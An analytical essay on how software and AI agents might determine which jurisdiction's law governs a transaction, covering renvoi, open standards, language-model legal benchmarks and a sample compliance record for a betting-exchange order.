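Code can apply choice-of-law rules only after someone has classified the dispute, because each rule covers a particular kind of case. Markovich, in *On the Formal Structure of Rules in Conflict of Laws*, represents each rule as a kind of case paired with the legal system that governs it.

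Suppose a state lets people sue to recover money they lost on unlicensed bets, and a Kalshi customer there does so. If the program classifies this as a contract claim, it will follow the exchange's terms and select New York law, but if it classifies the claim as a matter of gambling regulation, it will apply the state's own statute. The classification therefore determines who wins on the same facts. Markovich leaves classification as a question for further research.

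Another difficulty is renvoi, in which one country's choice-of-law rules select a second country's law, and the second country's rules point back to the first. Markovich describes the real case of Sándor Farkas, a Hungarian who moved to France, became a French citizen and died there, leaving a house in Hungary. His siblings began inheritance proceedings before a Hungarian notary. Hungary's rules selected French law because Farkas was a French citizen, but France's rules selected Hungarian law because the house was in Hungary. A program that kept following these references would never stop.

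van Berkel, Markovich and colleagues, in *Arguing About Choosing a Normative System*, solve this by making the program stop once a country appears twice, and by letting each country limit the number of references it will follow. Hungary's limit was one, with an exception for a reference back to Hungary, so the notary applied Hungarian inheritance law. In the formal version, that gives the house to the siblings, while French law would have given it to his partner.

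If his partner had started proceedings in France, and France had the same exception, the French notary would have applied French law. The code can follow each country's rules correctly, but it can't make the two countries agree. A legislature can do that, and under an EU regulation both countries now normally apply the law of the person's last habitual residence for deaths since August 2015.

The solution also assumes that each country has exactly one choice-of-law rule for each kind of case. American states often don't have a single rule, because their courts weigh several considerations. In the Kalshi dispute, federal and state law also refer to each other, and no lawmaker has said where to stop following the references.

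Open standards such as "most significant relationship" cause a different problem. In Dung and Sartor's example, a European convention presumed that a contract was most closely connected with the home country of the party providing the goods or service, unless the circumstances showed a closer connection with another country. Courts disagreed about how easily to set this presumption aside. A Dutch court followed it and applied Dutch law to a Dutch company's sale of a paper press, even though the buyer was French, a French agent had arranged the sale and the documents were in French. An English court set it aside and applied German law to a contract between the English band Oasis and a German concert organiser.

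Dung and Sartor's code for the English approach compares countries by a numerical "degree of connection" and selects the one with the higher number. The comparison is easy to program, but the code doesn't produce the numbers. To program an American court's "most significant relationship" test, someone would likewise have to decide how much weight to give a driver's home relative to the place of the crash.

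Rotolo and Sartor suggest borrowing a method that researchers use to model precedents. A program lists the factors for and against each result in past cases, then follows a precedent when the argument for the same result is at least as strong in the new case. In *Babcock v. Jackson*, the court applied New York law to two New Yorkers who crashed in Ontario. If they had crashed at home, the argument for New York law would have been stronger, so the program can follow the precedent in such a case. If the driver lives in Ontario, a factor is missing and the precedent no longer settles the case. The method can therefore handle easy cases automatically and identify the hard ones for a person.

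### What tests of language models measure

A language model needs no hand-written numbers, so it may seem a better fit for open standards. *CrossLex* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) appears to be the closest published test. It covers 55 legal issues under the laws of China, California and Germany, such as whether a 16-year-old's purchase of an online membership is binding. In the easiest task, the model gives the answer under one named law. In the next, it picks the option that combines the right answers for all three places. In the hardest, it matches each place to the right conclusion from a list.

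| Model | One named law | Choosing the combination | Matching all three | Matching, marked down for wrong citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.3% | 98.7% | 86.9% | 45.2% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 97.8% | 99.6% | 71.8% | 34.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 97.8% | 99.1% | 62.7% | 32.1% |
| GPT-5.6 | 99.6% | 98.1% | 43.7% | 16.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0% | 99.1% | 40.5% | 21.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.1% | 97.0% | 27.6% | 8.0% |

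Yang and colleagues conclude that models have learned the rules but often attach them to the wrong legal system. The table supports this better for some models than for others. GPT-5.6 matched each legal system correctly 47–51% of the time and all three 44% of the time, so when it failed it usually got all three wrong. A model that swapped two legal systems would still get the third right, so some of GPT-5.6's failures may instead come from how it laid out its answers. Gemini's scores follow the same pattern. Llama's errors look more like real confusion between legal systems, because it matched California correctly 78% of the time but China only 42%.

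The near-perfect scores also warrant some caution, because three other models had to agree on a question's answer before lawyers reviewed it. Two of those models were earlier versions of GPT and Gemini, so this step probably removed many questions that such models find hard.

Yang and colleagues gave models a search tool that retrieved relevant statutes, but the combined score for answers and citations improved only a little. Further training on the benchmark's own questions raised the scores of small models much more.

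*CrossLex* is still a general legal benchmark. Every question specifies which laws to apply, and none requires the model to decide which law governs a dispute with ties to two places. A high score shows that a model can probably state California's rule on minors' contracts, but not that it can determine when that rule applies.

### Whose law a model assumes

When a question doesn't mention a place, the model has to assume one or ask. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, gave seven American and Chinese models 60 short prompts, such as "legal protections against discrimination", in both English and Chinese. When told to give a single answer, the models relied on US rules in 74.5% of English replies and on China's in 53.3% of Chinese replies. All seven models showed this pattern, so the American models also tended to assume Chinese law when the prompt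 was in Chinese.

Without that instruction, the models more often gave general answers or compared several countries, especially in English. An agent placing an order is closer to the single-answer condition because it has to commit to one answer. The prompts were bare phrases rather than real requests, and an agent usually has other clues, such as a delivery address. But language is a poor clue, since a Chinese student in Toronto who asks about a rental deposit in Chinese needs Ontario's rules. Wang and Suresh also cite a report of accountants correcting AI advice that applied US tax rules to Canadians.

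*WildSEEK* (2026), a benchmark for information-seeking questions, fails a reply that treats American agencies, licences or employment rules as the norm when the question contains no sign of the user's country. The reply can still pass if it prominently states that the information is specific to the United States or prompts the user to check local rules. This exception works for advice, but a warning doesn't undo a purchase an agent has made under the wrong law.

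Models may also be more accurate about some places' laws than others. *Place Matters* (Curran, Sporne and colleagues, 2025) put 100 everyday legal problems to three models, setting each problem in Los Angeles, London and Sydney. Two lawyers checked the answers against the statutes and found that the rate of invented or misdescribed law varied significantly by city. In one case, a model cited a section on parole to support its answer about a defendant who flees before trial. The models date from late 2024, so the error rates are out of date, but a developer should still test each state separately.

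A model can also confuse the court that may hear a case with the law that governs it. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* explains from legal doctrine why the distinction is difficult, but it tests no models. In the running example, an agent might read that New York courts have jurisdiction over disputes with the exchange and wrongly conclude that only New York's gambling law matters. The paper considers giving the two questions to separate agents and having a third review their work. That would keep the questions apart, but each agent would still have to interpret vague terms such as "habitual residence".

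### Noticing that another state's law matters

Users usually don't point out the legal problem in a request, as the writer of an exam question does. When a user in New York asks an agent to call a hotel and record the call, the agent must notice that the hotel is in California before it can apply that state's consent rule.

None of these benchmarks measures this skill. A developer could test it with pairs of tasks that are identical except that the hotel is in Albany in one and San Diego in the other. The test would count how often the agent asks for consent before recording the San Diego call, and how often it needlessly raises a legal problem about the Albany call. A warning after the recording would count as a failure.

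If an agent answers 95% of direct questions about recording laws correctly but notices the problem in only 60% of the San Diego tasks, it will handle about 57% of those tasks properly (0.60 × 0.95 = 0.57). Perfect legal knowledge would raise that only to 60%.

Developers can use ordinary code to pause the agent before it pays, records, publishes or sends anything, and require it to enter where the user and the other party are. Models are much better at answering a direct question about jurisdiction than at noticing the issue unprompted. Such a check will miss legal problems that arise later, as when a client in Munich uses a ranking of job applicants that an agent produced in Chicago.

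### A sample record for the football order

Such a check should produce a record that both software and lawyers can read. The sample below shows how the record might have looked on November 9, 2026, for the New Jersey resident in Las Vegas. "Settled" means no serious dispute affects the order. "Split" means courts disagree and no higher court has resolved the disagreement. "Suspended" means a court order currently prevents enforcement, so a law can be both split and suspended.

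| Candidate law | Connecting factor | Evidence and confidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada gambling law | Where the user is when sending the bet | Phone GPS at 14:05, high | Split, but Nevada may enforce it |
| New Jersey gambling law | The user's home | Billing address from 2024, medium | Split and suspended |
| Virginia gambling law | The server that sends the order | Hosting company's records, high | Split, no appeals court ruling there |
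| California gambling law | The developer's place of business | Company records, high | Split, but the Ninth Circuit's reasoning favours the state |
| New York gambling law | The exchange's place of business | Exchange's terms, high | Split, case pending |
| New York contract law | The parties' choice | Clause in the exchange's terms, high | Settled |

The confidence level applies only to the fact. The developer can be sure that the server is in Virginia and still doubt that Virginia's gambling law covers it. Estimates of whether each law forbids the order belong in the decision rule that weighs acting against refusing.

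| Candidate law | Default action | Who may override it | When the entry expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada gambling law | Refuse | Nobody, though better evidence may correct the location | Location after 30 minutes, law after 30 days or a new ruling |
| New Jersey gambling law | Allow while the injunction lasts | The developer's lawyer, who may refuse sooner | After 30 days or a new ruling |
| Virginia, California and New York gambling law | Escalate once for all such orders, and refuse until a lawyer answers | The developer's lawyer | After 90 days or a new ruling |
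| New York contract law | Accept the terms | The user | When the terms change |

The agent follows the strictest default, so it refuses the order.

Code can fill in the evidence, the time of each reading and the expiry dates. It can also find the governing-law clause, apply the default action and check court dockets for new rulings. Kolt and colleagues distinguish formal guarantees of compliance from probabilistic ones. A programmer can come close to a formal guarantee that the agent never places an order while the record is marked "refuse", but can't come close to one that the record is correct.

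Listing the candidate laws and the connecting factors takes judgement, because somebody has to classify the issue and read each statute and the cases interpreting it. Choosing the default action also takes judgement, because it depends on how much risk the developer will accept. A model can draft these entries for a lawyer to approve. Curran and colleagues found that models made fewer errors when they gave the same answer repeatedly in ten attempts. A developer could therefore send a lawyer the entries on which the model's drafts differ, and check a sample of the rest in case the model repeated the same mistake in every draft.

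Only a court or legislature can change the status from "split" to "settled". *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* points out that a judge must decide a case even when the law is unclear. An agent has no such duty and no authority to end the dispute. The developer can choose who may override a default, but cannot give anyone the power to waive Nevada's law.

*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a similar mechanism, in which software checks each of an agent's acts against the legislation and court decisions in force at that moment. Somebody still has to update the software's record of the law. The developer should also keep expired entries, because a court will usually apply the law that was in force when the agent placed the order.

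When the user flies home to Newark, a new GPS reading removes Nevada from the list. The agent can place the order if the lawyer has cleared the Virginia, California and New York entries.
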